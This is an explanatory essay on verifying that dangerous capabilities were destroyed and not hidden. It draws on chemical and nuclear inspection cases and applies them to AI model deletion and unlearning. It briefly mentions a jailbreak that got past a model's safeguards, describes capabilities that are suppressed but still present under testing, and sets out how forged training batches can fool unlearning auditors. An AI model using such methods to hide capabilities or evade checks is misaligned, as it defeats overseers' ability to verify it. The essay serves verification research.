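# Verifying that a dangerous capability has been destroyed and not hidden

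## What it takes to show that something was destroyed and not hidden

In arms control, verification means gathering and weighing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations, a definition that *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) takes from the United Nations' disarmament researchers. Much of this work concerns things that exist, such as missiles in silos or uranium in a reactor, but some of it concerns things that are supposed to no longer exist. A government may announce that it has destroyed its chemical weapons, or an AI developer may announce that it has deleted a dangerous model, or that a model still on sale can no longer help anyone build a weapon. Outsiders then have to judge whether the weapons, model or capability are gone or only hidden.

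Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, in September 2013 and submitted a list of what it held. Other member states destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, and the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several sites Syria had never listed. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports both the verified destruction and the find. Inspectors had been unable since 2014 to confirm that Syria's list was accurate or complete, as UN News (2026) noted after the find. Their certifications were accurate, but covered only what Syria had chosen to declare.

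### Destroyed, hidden, blocked

When someone says "they no longer have it", the capability may be destroyed, hidden or blocked. If it is destroyed, getting it back would be about as hard as building it the first time. If it is hidden, it is intact somewhere and its owner denies that it exists. If it is blocked, it still exists and nobody denies it, but someone has cut off access, as when a bunker of nerve agent sits under an inspector's seal until it can be incinerated. All three look the same from a distance because nobody is using the capability.

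An unusually clear example of blocking came from AI in the summer of 2026. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time. Three days later the US government applied export controls to them (the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners) and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect a global kill switch and noted that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. The shutdown removed only access to the models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

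In those nineteen days Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the exchange and stops the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. The company did not have to rebuild anything. A customer who tried to reach Fable 5 on 20 June would have got no answer whether Anthropic had turned the model off or wiped every disk it was stored on.

The two models also illustrate a less obvious kind of blocking, since they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic rated it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. That may be a fair description of the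 product, but the underlying model still has those capabilities because it is the same one used in Mythos 5.

How well the block works is a separate question. The June order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that the safeguards don't trigger. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that its new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. It also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. Even if a block is very strong, a verifier should still record the capability as "blocked". A blocked capability becomes a hidden one if its owner tells an inspector that it is gone.

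### What an AI model is, and two claims about it

The models could come back so quickly because a model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which start out more or less random. The developer's computers present a stretch of text with the next piece missing, the model guesses the missing piece, and a procedure nudges the weights to make the right answer more likely. The computers repeat this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for following instructions, solving problems, and refusing requests it should refuse.

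A model's knowledge of chemistry is spread through the same weights that hold its grammar and arithmetic, so a developer cannot open the file and delete a recipe for nerve agent. Just Security points out that a system with given weights also behaves differently depending on how users prompt it, which other systems it connects to, and whether anyone has fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training. A developer can use it to teach a model to refuse requests, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo that training.

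A developer who wants to reassure the world about a dangerous model can make one of two claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

One possible claim is that the model has been deleted. This is true only if every copy is gone, including backups, snapshots that developers save during training, copies on rented servers, and descendants fine-tuned from the original. The verifier has no object to examine and has to determine whether another copy exists somewhere else, which is the same problem that arose in Syria.

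The other claim is that the developer has removed one capability from a model that stays in use. In this case the verifier has the model and can test it for as long as the budget lasts. But it is hard to tell whether the capability is gone from the weights or the model has only stopped displaying it. The second outcome is called suppression, and it is much easier to achieve.

Removing a capability means altering a copy of the weights, and the unaltered copy still exists unless someone deletes it. If the developer keeps it on a backup drive, the developer still has the capability, even if the removal was perfect. Anyone who claims that a capability is gone from the company, and not just from its product, is therefore also claiming that the earlier version has been deleted.

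### Correct lists and complete lists

Most knowledge about checking such claims comes from a few international inspectorates. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy existing stocks and former production plants on a timetable and under inspection. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that technical staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) establish the facts, while the member states, mainly through an Executive Council, make the political judgement about whether someone broke the rules.

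After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNMOVIC replaced it at the end of 1999 and had inspectors in the country from November 2002 until just before the invasion of March 2003. The Council imposed the inspections on a defeated Iraq and gave inspectors rights of access that no treaty body has.

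The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, handles the nuclear side. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept its "safeguards", a system of accounts, measurements, cameras and visits meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The scale is considerable: some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, by the count of Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

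Verifying destruction relies heavily on a declaration, the inspected party's formal account of what it holds, held or destroyed. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. The IAEA defines safeguards as the means by which its staff independently verify both, but for decades it was much better equipped to verify correctness. Inspectors went to the places a state had declared and checked that the declared material was there. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 exposed this weakness, and over the next two years the agency's governing bodies affirmed that it also had to verify the absence of undeclared material, as the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts. By the IAEA's own account, it had always had the right to look at everything but little capability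 to use that right, and a multi-year reform programme followed.

Completeness is the harder half to show, because a declaration can be incomplete even if no one is lying. Syria's present government has cooperated closely with the inspectors but still may not know what its predecessor left behind. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not believe that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). This limit matters when reading official statements. The OPCW (2023) announced that the last weapon from the stockpiles declared by all member states had been irreversibly destroyed. That announcement covered only declared weapons, so the bombs that turned up in Syria less than three years later do not make it false.

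The same two questions, whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, apply to a developer. Suppose a company lists forty copies of a model and an inspector watches the erasure of all forty. The declaration was correct, but watching those erasures cannot show that it was complete, because the company may have kept a copy it didn't list.

### How much an empty search is worth

An inspector who doubts that a list is complete goes looking, and usually finds nothing. How reassuring that is depends on what the search could have found. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that something is hidden, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it were there. Assume that the search never "finds" something that does not exist. Then after an empty search:

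probability that something is hidden = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 countries in the same position have a hidden stock, so *p* is 20%. A search that finds a hidden stock 70% of the time exposes 140 of the 200 and misses 60. Searches of the 800 honest countries also find nothing. Of the 860 empty searches, 60 missed a hidden stock. An empty search therefore lowers the probability that a country has a hidden stock from 20% to about 7%.

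If inspectors can visit only declared sites, where a cheat would hide nothing, they will expose none of the 200. They will find nothing in any of the 1,000 countries, so the probability that a given country is hiding something stays at 20%. Even after years of scrupulous work, they would learn a good deal about whether a declaration was correct but nothing about whether it was complete.

*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an extensive covert weapons programme in Iraq before 1991, in addition to and partly near the open research that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors were sometimes close to the covert work, but this helped little because their routine did not take them to it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that inspections designed around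 declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in every such case the weapons programme came to light or its owners gave it up before they had a bomb. The stronger system that followed has no known major failures, but a hidden programme that nobody ever found would not appear in the record.

Under the same formula, an observer who starts out at 50% and sees the 70% search come up empty ends at 23%, so two governments with different starting estimates can read the same inspection report, reason correctly, and disagree about whether to worry. A second search helps only if it has different blind spots. A second, independent 70% search would bring the original 7% down to about 2%, but searching the same buildings with the same instruments may add almost nothing. *d* is also an estimate, made about an opponent who has some idea where inspectors look and can choose a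 hiding place accordingly. For an AI model, the "search" is often a set of test questions, and *d* is the chance that those questions would draw out a skill the model really has. That chance may be close to zero if the model has learned to decline and the testers do nothing more than ask.

### Where the comparison with weapons holds, and where it strains

Much carries over from chemical and nuclear inspection to AI. In both cases the owner knows far more than the inspector, may have reasons to keep what it promised to give up, and has legitimate secrets to protect. The arithmetic for weighing a search that finds nothing is the same, and so is the need for realism about cheating. Mittelsteadt advises assuming that an actor with enough will and money can get around any given check. He borrows the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that verification should be good enough to detect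 a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

The comparison between chemical weapons and model weights also starts to weaken at Nitze's standard, because the standard assumes that violations vary in size. A tonne of chemical agent in a secret bunker is missing from somewhere else, and making a second tonne takes precursor chemicals and a plant. If inspectors destroy nine tenths of an arsenal, only a tenth remains, and it degrades with age. Buried barrels that the OPCW sampled in Syria, for example, held a warfare agent along with its breakdown product. Model weights are information, so copying them leaves the original unchanged and creates no shortfall in anybody's accounts. The copy is as good as the original and can be copied again, so a developer that erases thirty-nine of forty copies has, for practical purposes, destroyed nothing. Once the weights are published, the developer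 loses control over them entirely, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Weights are also hard to detect. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium partly because, as Baker explains, both are relatively rare and emit radiation. A file on a disk is not rare and emits no radiation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, instead of checking whether a prohibited substance is present. They add that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely stayed the same since 1997.

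Some of the differences make the AI inspector's job easier. Analysis uses up a chemical sample, but testers can run a model as often as they like and start again from an identical copy if they damage it. Weights are also easy to copy, but people can run their own copy only if they have, in Rozenshtein's phrase, "enough computing power". For the largest models, that means a lot of specialised physical hardware, which inspectors can count. Baker's case that nuclear-style verification could carry over to AI rests on this hardware. However, his proposals concern the training of new models, and an inspector could locate every chip without knowing what is stored on the disks.

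## Deciding what counts as destroyed

Before anyone can check a claim of destruction, the parties have to agree on what counts as destruction. For chemical weapons, paragraph 12 of Part IV(A) of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (Federation of American Scientists copy) defines it as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons. The process must also make shells, bombs and other devices unusable "in an irreversible manner".

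### What the Convention requires

The word "essentially" applies to the chemicals and not to the munitions. The annex gives no reason for the difference, but the chemistry suggests one. A shell sawn into pieces cannot hold agent, and melting down the steel to cast another makes a new shell. Nerve agent turns into other compounds when it burns or reacts, and a chemist with enough money might turn some of those back into agent. No industrial process converts every molecule, either. Under the annex, each state must report a destruction plant's "designed destruction efficiency", what comes out of the plant and where it ends up. No state could meet a standard of absolute irreversibility, so the practical question is whether the leftovers would be of real help to someone who wants the weapon back.

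States may choose their own method, but they may not dump weapons in any body of water, bury them on land or burn them in open pits. A dumped or buried drum still contains agent until it corrodes, so dumping and burial put a weapon out of reach without destroying it. Open burning does destroy agent, but nobody can measure how much, and the annex requires a process that inspectors can verify. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets a state leave out of its declaration any weapons buried on its territory before 1977, provided they stay buried, and any dumped at sea before 1985, even though these weapons don't meet the treaty's own definition of destruction.

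Destruction was harder to define for factories, because much of what is in them is ordinary chemical equipment. A state must first close a weapons plant by disconnecting the equipment, sealing pipes with metal plates and cutting off road and rail access, which blocks the capability but does not destroy it. The state must then physically destroy the plant's buildings and equipment, including the standard items. In "exceptional cases of compelling need" the member states may instead let it convert the plant to civilian use. In that case, the state must destroy all the specialised equipment, remove whatever distinguishes the buildings from those of a normal plant, and give inspectors unimpeded access for ten years.

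Under the treaty, a converted plant must not be "more capable of being reconverted" to weapons production than any other peaceful plant that doesn't handle the most restricted chemicals. Similarly, if a state temporarily uses a weapons plant to destroy weapons, reactivating that plant must take at least as long as reactivating one that is closed and under maintenance.

A comparative standard carries over to AI better than the word "irreversible" does. A developer with data and computers can train almost any capability back into a model, so removal is rarely irreversible in the strict sense. But a verifier can ask whether the capability would be easier to restore to this model than to train into one that never had it.

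The Convention does not require states to destroy knowledge. They must destroy their chemical weapons and production plants, but they only have to declare the laboratories and test sites they used mainly to develop those weapons. The treaty also protects the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. Chemists who ran a nerve-agent programme therefore keep their knowledge. This limit was sensible because inspectors cannot check what a person has forgotten, and knowledge is not a weapon without precursors or a plant.

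An AI model's knowledge is hard to separate from the means of using it, because the weights both hold the knowledge and apply it. A model needs no factory to write attack software, so a standard that let it keep its knowledge would often leave the dangerous capability intact.

The treaty's definition of destruction still works when a developer deletes a whole model. The developer's researchers remember how they built it and may still have the training data, but they would have to pay for another training run to rebuild it. Snapshots saved partway through training must also be deleted, because they would make that run much cheaper.

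### Four standards for a model that stays in use

When a developer says it has removed one capability from a model, the weakest standard is that the model refuses to show it, for example when a tester asks for help with a nerve agent. A refusal is little evidence that the capability is gone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a model to refuse discourages it from using a capability on common requests but leaves the capability in place.

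A more demanding standard is that the model fails to show the capability under varied questioning. Testers rephrase the request, try jailbreaks, supply hints, or compress the weights to try to disrupt whatever is suppressing the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model that did not reveal the information under any of these four kinds of attack after unlearning, a procedure that changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The paper is about how further training can reverse unlearning, so a model can meet this standard and still be close to regaining the capability.

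The next standard is that restoring the capability by fine-tuning the altered model should take as much training as teaching it to a similar model that never saw the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues call their version of this comparison model an "oracle" and train it on the original data after filtering out everything directly related to the unwanted capability. A model can match the oracle's behaviour and still fail this standard. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary model to give almost exactly the oracle's answers, and it still relearned the missing skill much faster than the oracle learned it.

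The most demanding standard is statistical. It requires that no test could distinguish the altered model from one trained without the data. Researchers who study unlearning for privacy usually start from this standard, because a person who asks a company to delete their records wants the model to be as if the company had never had them.

The cost standard best fits how the Convention treats destruction for converted plants. It is also the standard this subject most needs, because someone who steals the weights cares how much work remains to restore the capability.

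### Restoring a capability as a ratio of costs

A verifier can write the cost standard as a ratio:

*R* = cost of restoring the capability in the altered model / cost of teaching it to the never-trained comparison model

Testers should measure both amounts of fine-tuning to the same target score on the same test, and each should be the smallest they can find after trying several methods. If *R* is close to 1, the altered model gives an attacker no head start. If it is close to 0, nearly everything that produced the capability is still in the model.

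In a hypothetical example, the target is a score of 75% on a weapons chemistry test, and the comparison model needs 4,000 hours of chip time to reach it. A model altered by one method needs 80 hours, so *R*, the ratio of the two times, is 0.02 and the capability was only suppressed. A model altered by a second method needs 3,600 hours, so *R* is 0.9. Whether 0.9 counts as destroyed depends on how much the chip time varies between repeated runs, and the parties should agree on the threshold before they see any results.

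The idea has a precedent in image recognition, where Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) introduced an "Anamnesis Index" in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*. The index is based on how long a model takes to relearn what it was supposed to forget. According to a survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), values near 1 indicate effective unlearning, and values far below 1 suggest that some information is left.

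One weakness of the ratio is that it measures only a head start. If chip time costs $2.50 an hour, the 4,000 hours in the example cost $10,000, so even at an *R* of exactly 1, anyone with the weights and $10,000 could add the capability. The treaty's rule for converted plants has the same gap, since an ordinary chemical plant is also partway to being a weapons plant. A verifier should therefore report the cost of adding the capability alongside the ratio.

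*R* can also exceed 1, which is not necessarily a good sign. *UNO* (2025) gave a short burst of relearning to image-generating models that had undergone unlearning and to models retrained without the data. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. A model that resists relearning more strongly than one that never knew the material may be damaged or may be resisting that particular kind of training, and neither means that the knowledge is gone.

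The hardest practical problem is getting the comparison model, one trained without the dangerous material. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a large language model is generally infeasible and that outside auditors can't access the proprietary data. For the largest models, a verifier would probably have to run the comparison on smaller ones and extrapolate, or use models that other developers trained on filtered data to estimate how much training it takes to teach the skill.

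### The formal definition of unlearning

Because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, two training runs on the same data give different models. The statistical standard therefore compares the probabilities of ending up with various models. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives the strictest form, "exact" unlearning, in which the altered model and a retrained one have identical probability distributions. The usual relaxation allows a small difference, which two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), control. For every set of possible models *S*:

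Pr[*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *U*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *U*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. The symbols mean the following:

- *D* is all the training data, *U* is the part to forget, and *D* ∖ *U* is what remains.
- *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*D*) is the original model and *A*(*D* ∖ *U*) is a model retrained without the forgotten data.
- *M* is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the data and the list of what to forget, and produces the altered model.
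- *S* is any collection of models that a tester cares about, "∈ *S*" means that the model belongs to it, and Pr is the probability of that.
- ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ in proportion, through the factor e^ε, where e is about 2.718.
- δ is a small extra allowance on top, mostly for rare events.

Suppose *S* is the set of models that score above 75% on the weapons chemistry test, and 2% of retrained models would score that high by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the chance that the altered model scores that high is at most 1.105 × 2% + 0.1%, or about 2.3%. (These numbers are also invented.) If ε and δ are both zero, the altered model has the same chance of scoring above 75% as a retrained model.

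*S* can be any collection of models, including those that relearn weapons chemistry within 100 hours of chip time. A procedure that satisfies the definition with small ε and δ therefore also does well on the cost standard, as long as the comparison model was retrained without *U*.

But the definition covers only the data in *U*, and a capability can survive the removal of that data. If *U* contains a hundred documents on nerve agents and the remaining data contains a thousand more, a model retrained without the hundred would still learn about nerve agents from the rest. An altered model that matched the retrained one would satisfy the definition and keep the capability. Lee and colleagues therefore separate two aims. Privacy researchers want to remove the influence of particular records, while someone worried about weapons wants to remove the ability, whichever data it came from.

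The definition is also hard to check because *S* ranges over every possible collection of models and the inequality describes what a procedure would produce over many runs, but an inspector usually has one file. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* calls definitions that depend on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes replacing them with a statistical test on the model's outputs.

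### Why weights cannot prove what a model was trained on

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights cannot prove unlearning, because the same weights could have come from different data.

They compare training to building a Lego castle out of bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend asks for a brick back, you could hand over an identical, unused brick from another friend and leave the castle alone. If you are good at painting, you could also make other bricks look identical. Nobody can tell whose bricks are in the castle by looking at it.

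The equivalent of painting relies on how training works. Each training step usually updates the weights using a batch of examples, applying the average of the nudges that the individual examples would give. To hide the use of one example, a dishonest developer goes through each step that used it and searches for a batch without it that gives almost the same average nudge. Averages over large batches vary little, so such a batch is often easy to find. Thudi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of success approaches certainty as batches grow. They also tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, using random sampling alone to find the replacement batches. With batches of 1,000 examples, the weights after a forged step differed from the real ones by about one part in a million on their measure of distance.

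Suppose an auditor demands a training log with saved copies of the weights and the batch of data used for each update. The developer hands over the real saved copies with forged batches that omit the example. The auditor repeats each step, finds that it leads to the next saved copy within a small tolerance, and wrongly concludes that the developer trained the model without the example, when the developer has changed nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that there is "no universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights". An auditor can only check a developer's claim that it ran a particular procedure, and outsiders must be able to scrutinise that procedure.

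Later work has weakened the practical attack on logs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the small errors that appear when an honest auditor repeats a training step on different hardware. Existing forgeries produced errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that the chance of stumbling on forging data is vanishingly small unless someone engineers it, which a cheating developer would have every reason to do. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines defences against two known attacks with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a computation took place without revealing its contents. This work helps an auditor who has a detailed log, but not one who has only the final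 weights.

The argument rules out proof about a model's past, but a verifier can still measure what the model can do now, which is what matters for a dangerous capability. If two developers reach identical weights from different data, their models have identical capabilities and need the same amount of training to relearn a removed one. The difference in data matters to someone who wants a medical record deleted and cares whether the company used it, but not to someone worried about what the model can do with nerve agents. Comparing weights can't replace testing, because models with very different weights can behave almost identically, as Chundawat and colleagues note.

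The test still depends on the training history of the comparison model. *R* is meaningful only if that model never saw the dangerous material, and a verifier can't confirm this from its weights either. In the earlier example, a developer could secretly train the comparison model on weapons chemistry and then suppress what it learned. If the comparison model relearned the material in 85 hours, *R* for the badly altered model would rise from 0.02 to 0.94. The verifier can guard against this by training the comparison model or watching the developer train it. Reporting relearning times in hours also helps, because 85 hours would look suspiciously short.

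### Knowledge with both dangerous and legitimate uses

Even a perfect test for a capability requires a definition of that capability, and in chemistry and biology dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Someone who treats pesticide poisoning needs to know how nerve agents act on the body, because many pesticides work the same way. If removing a capability meant removing everything that might contribute to it, the model would be useless to a toxicologist, and no developer would agree to the removal.

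The Convention addresses the same difficulty by defining chemical weapons by their intended use instead of banning substances outright. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon except where a state intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A state may therefore use chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs. Even the most restricted agents are legal for research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, up to a total of one tonne per state. The main site that makes them may not use reaction vessels larger than 100 litres, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare them.

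The quantity of a chemical agent is evidence of its purpose, since nobody needs 500 tonnes of sarin to test gas masks. A model's knowledge has no comparable quantity, because one copy can answer the same question a million times without using anything up. Inspecting the weights doesn't reveal a purpose either, because the purpose depends on who is asking, and the same explanation may help a doctor or a poisoner.

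Level of skill is probably the nearest substitute for quantity. A developer and a verifier could agree that a model may explain how nerve agents harm people and how antidotes work, but may not guide a novice through producing them or fix the steps that go wrong. Separate tests can measure these two levels, but it is less clear that a developer can separate them in the weights. Lee and colleagues ran their main experiments on skills that are fairly easy to separate, such as Korean from English, or multiplication and division from addition and subtraction. Qiu and colleagues report that removing everything about a subject is significantly harder than removing particular passages, partly because subjects are connected. They add that texts about an unwanted subject contain many unrelated words, so simple methods often damage the model's general ability.

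The division should work best for details that are hard to work out from general principles, such as the conditions under which a particular reaction succeeds, and worst for general skills. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step both in fixing it and in exploiting it, so no filter can remove the ability to exploit flaws and leave the ability to fix them. As models get better at reasoning, they will work out more of the details themselves, including the comparison model. *R* could then stay at 1 while both models became dangerous.

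For skills that can't be divided, the treaty's provision for a small licensed facility may be a better guide than its definition of destruction. A developer could keep the capability in one closely watched copy for defensive work, much as Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners, though the capability would then be blocked rather than destroyed.

Where dangerous knowledge can be separated from legitimate chemistry, someone has to decide which documents to leave out of the comparison model's training data. That choice determines what counts as the weapon. The parties should make it before testing starts, because otherwise a developer whose model fails can reclassify whatever dangerous knowledge remains as legitimate chemistry.

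## Establishing what existed before destruction

Inspectors need a baseline, an account of how much existed before the destruction began, and it has to rest on more than the owner's word. Suppose they watch a state burn 1,000 tonnes of nerve agent. They can't tell from the amount burned, or from the empty bunker it came out of, whether that was the whole stock or whether the state made 1,200 tonnes and the other 200 are somewhere else.

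### What a chemical weapons declaration contains

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the baseline starts as a detailed list. Part IV(A) of the treaty's annex, which FAS reproduces, requires a state to list the total quantity of each chemical and the name, coordinates and site diagram of every storage facility, down to the individual bunkers. For each site, the state lists the chemicals, how it stores them, the type, calibre and number of munitions, and the weight of chemical each munition is meant to hold. It must also list empty shells made for chemical use.

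These entries overlap, so inspectors can check them against each other. If a state lists 2,000 shells with 3 kg of sarin in each, its total for sarin in those shells should be six tonnes. A false figure in one entry will contradict another unless the state adjusts them all.

Most of the list describes the present, but a state must also declare chemical weapons it has sent or received since 1946 if the amount exceeded one tonne of any one chemical in a year. The state names the other country, gives the dates and says as precisely as possible where the weapons are now. Each transfer should therefore appear in both countries' declarations. For transfers before 1970, a state with patchy records may declare the information it has and explain the gaps.

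The state must stop all movement of weapons out of storage, except for destruction, by the time it submits the declaration. Inspectors then visit promptly to identify the chemicals and count the munitions. They can attach markers to what they have counted, and they place seals that show if anyone removes stock during the count. Without seals and markers, a state could truck the same shells between bunkers and have them counted twice to make up for shells it had hidden.

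These measures work well for establishing that a declaration is correct, but inspectors don't seal a bunker that the state has left off its list. To judge whether the declaration is complete, they need evidence of how much the state ever produced.

### Rebuilding South Africa's production history

The fullest attempt to reconstruct past production took place in South Africa, which had built six simple nuclear bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Technicians melted down the cores, and by 6 September 1991 the state arms company, Armscor, had returned the uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which had produced it. South Africa signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA ten days later.

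South Africa declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium but did not mention the bombs. Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, later argued that it had no duty to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies only from the date a country joins. But the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

Inspectors could weigh and sample the uranium on hand. To find out whether it was all there, they had to work out how much the closed pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria had produced since the 1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s. They covered what went into the plant, what came out, which sections were running and, from 1980, how much electricity the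 plant used.

In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections by former inspectors, one describes recreating fifteen years of operations with hand calculators. The team also took samples of the records to forensic agencies in several countries, including the FBI. The agencies dated the ink and paper, and their results all agreed. The inspector had never doubted the records, because the people who kept them had personal quirks that he thought nobody could fake.

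South Africa let the team visit every site it asked to see. Stumpf describes a standing invitation to go "anywhere, any time, any place", within reason. But the inspectors did not always learn what they were looking at. In 1992 they visited an air force range in the Kalahari desert and saw a corrugated metal building, which their hosts called a store and workshop. The IAEA reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there, and no one had. Stumpf later wrote that South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed at the site in 1987, over one of two shafts drilled for a nuclear test.

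After De Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993, inspectors could ask about it more easily. They interviewed the people who had run it and compared the AEC's accounts with Armscor's. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this audit showed that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned. The team also matched identification numbers on surviving bomb parts to the logbooks that recorded how each weapon was built. But nobody had logged the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because the staff thought of it as ordinary metal.

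### The material balance

Inspectors compare production with what remains by drawing up a material balance. In its general form:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + made + imported) − (used + exported + destroyed + measured losses) − stock on hand

An enrichment plant makes no new uranium. It divides natural uranium, of which 0.711% is the isotope uranium-235, into a small amount of product that is rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to end up in one of the two, apart from losses, so the equation becomes:

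unaccounted for = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails − measured losses − uranium-235 in the product on hand

This example uses round numbers close to those of the South African plant and assumes no measured losses and a single enriched product. The feed is 371,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 2,638 kg of uranium-235. The tails weigh 370,000 kg and average 0.456% uranium-235, so they contain 1,687 kg of it. The product should therefore contain about 951 kg of uranium-235. If the owner can show only 850 kg, about 100 kg is unaccounted for.

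Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reports the AEC's estimate that its figure for the average uranium-235 content of the tails had a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. For 370,000 kg of tails, that is about 263 kg of uranium-235. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin, about 525 kg. On this evidence alone, a missing 100 kg, or even 500 kg, could be either theft or measurement error.

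Albright (2015) estimates in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that the seven bomb cores held about 385 kg of highly enriched uranium in total. That is roughly 48 kg of uranium-235 per core. At that amount per bomb, the smallest diversion this material balance could reliably reveal was about eleven bombs' worth. If the plant had measured its tails to within 0.005 percentage points, the margin would have been about 37 kg, less than one bomb's worth.

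The tails were badly measured because depleted uranium is worth very little. The AEC measured its enriched product carefully but took much less care with what it regarded as waste. Cochran writes that the tails were stored in some 600 cylinders (Stumpf's figure is more than 270), typically filled in five or six layers, and that their uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years. A sample from the top of a cylinder was therefore a poor guide to the rest.

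### The discrepancy and the doubts

The IAEA's first calculation, in 1992, showed an "apparent discrepancy", but the agency never published its size. South African officials said publicly that the margin of error, 526 kg, was more than five times the discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this that the discrepancy was between 88 and 105 kg of uranium-235, about two bombs' worth.

Inspectors addressed the problem in two ways. They re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown to improve the balance, using technical reports on chemical losses specific to this plant's gas mixture and building materials. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, based on which parts had run and when. This estimate was valuable because it did not depend on knowing what was in the tails. To hide an extra 100 kg from it, South Africa would have had to falsify the operating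 logs consistently over years and make them match the electricity figures.

In September 1993, after 21 months, the IAEA reported that it had substantially reduced the discrepancy and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made. This careful wording was justified because the evidence strongly supported a consistent history but couldn't show that every kilogram was present.

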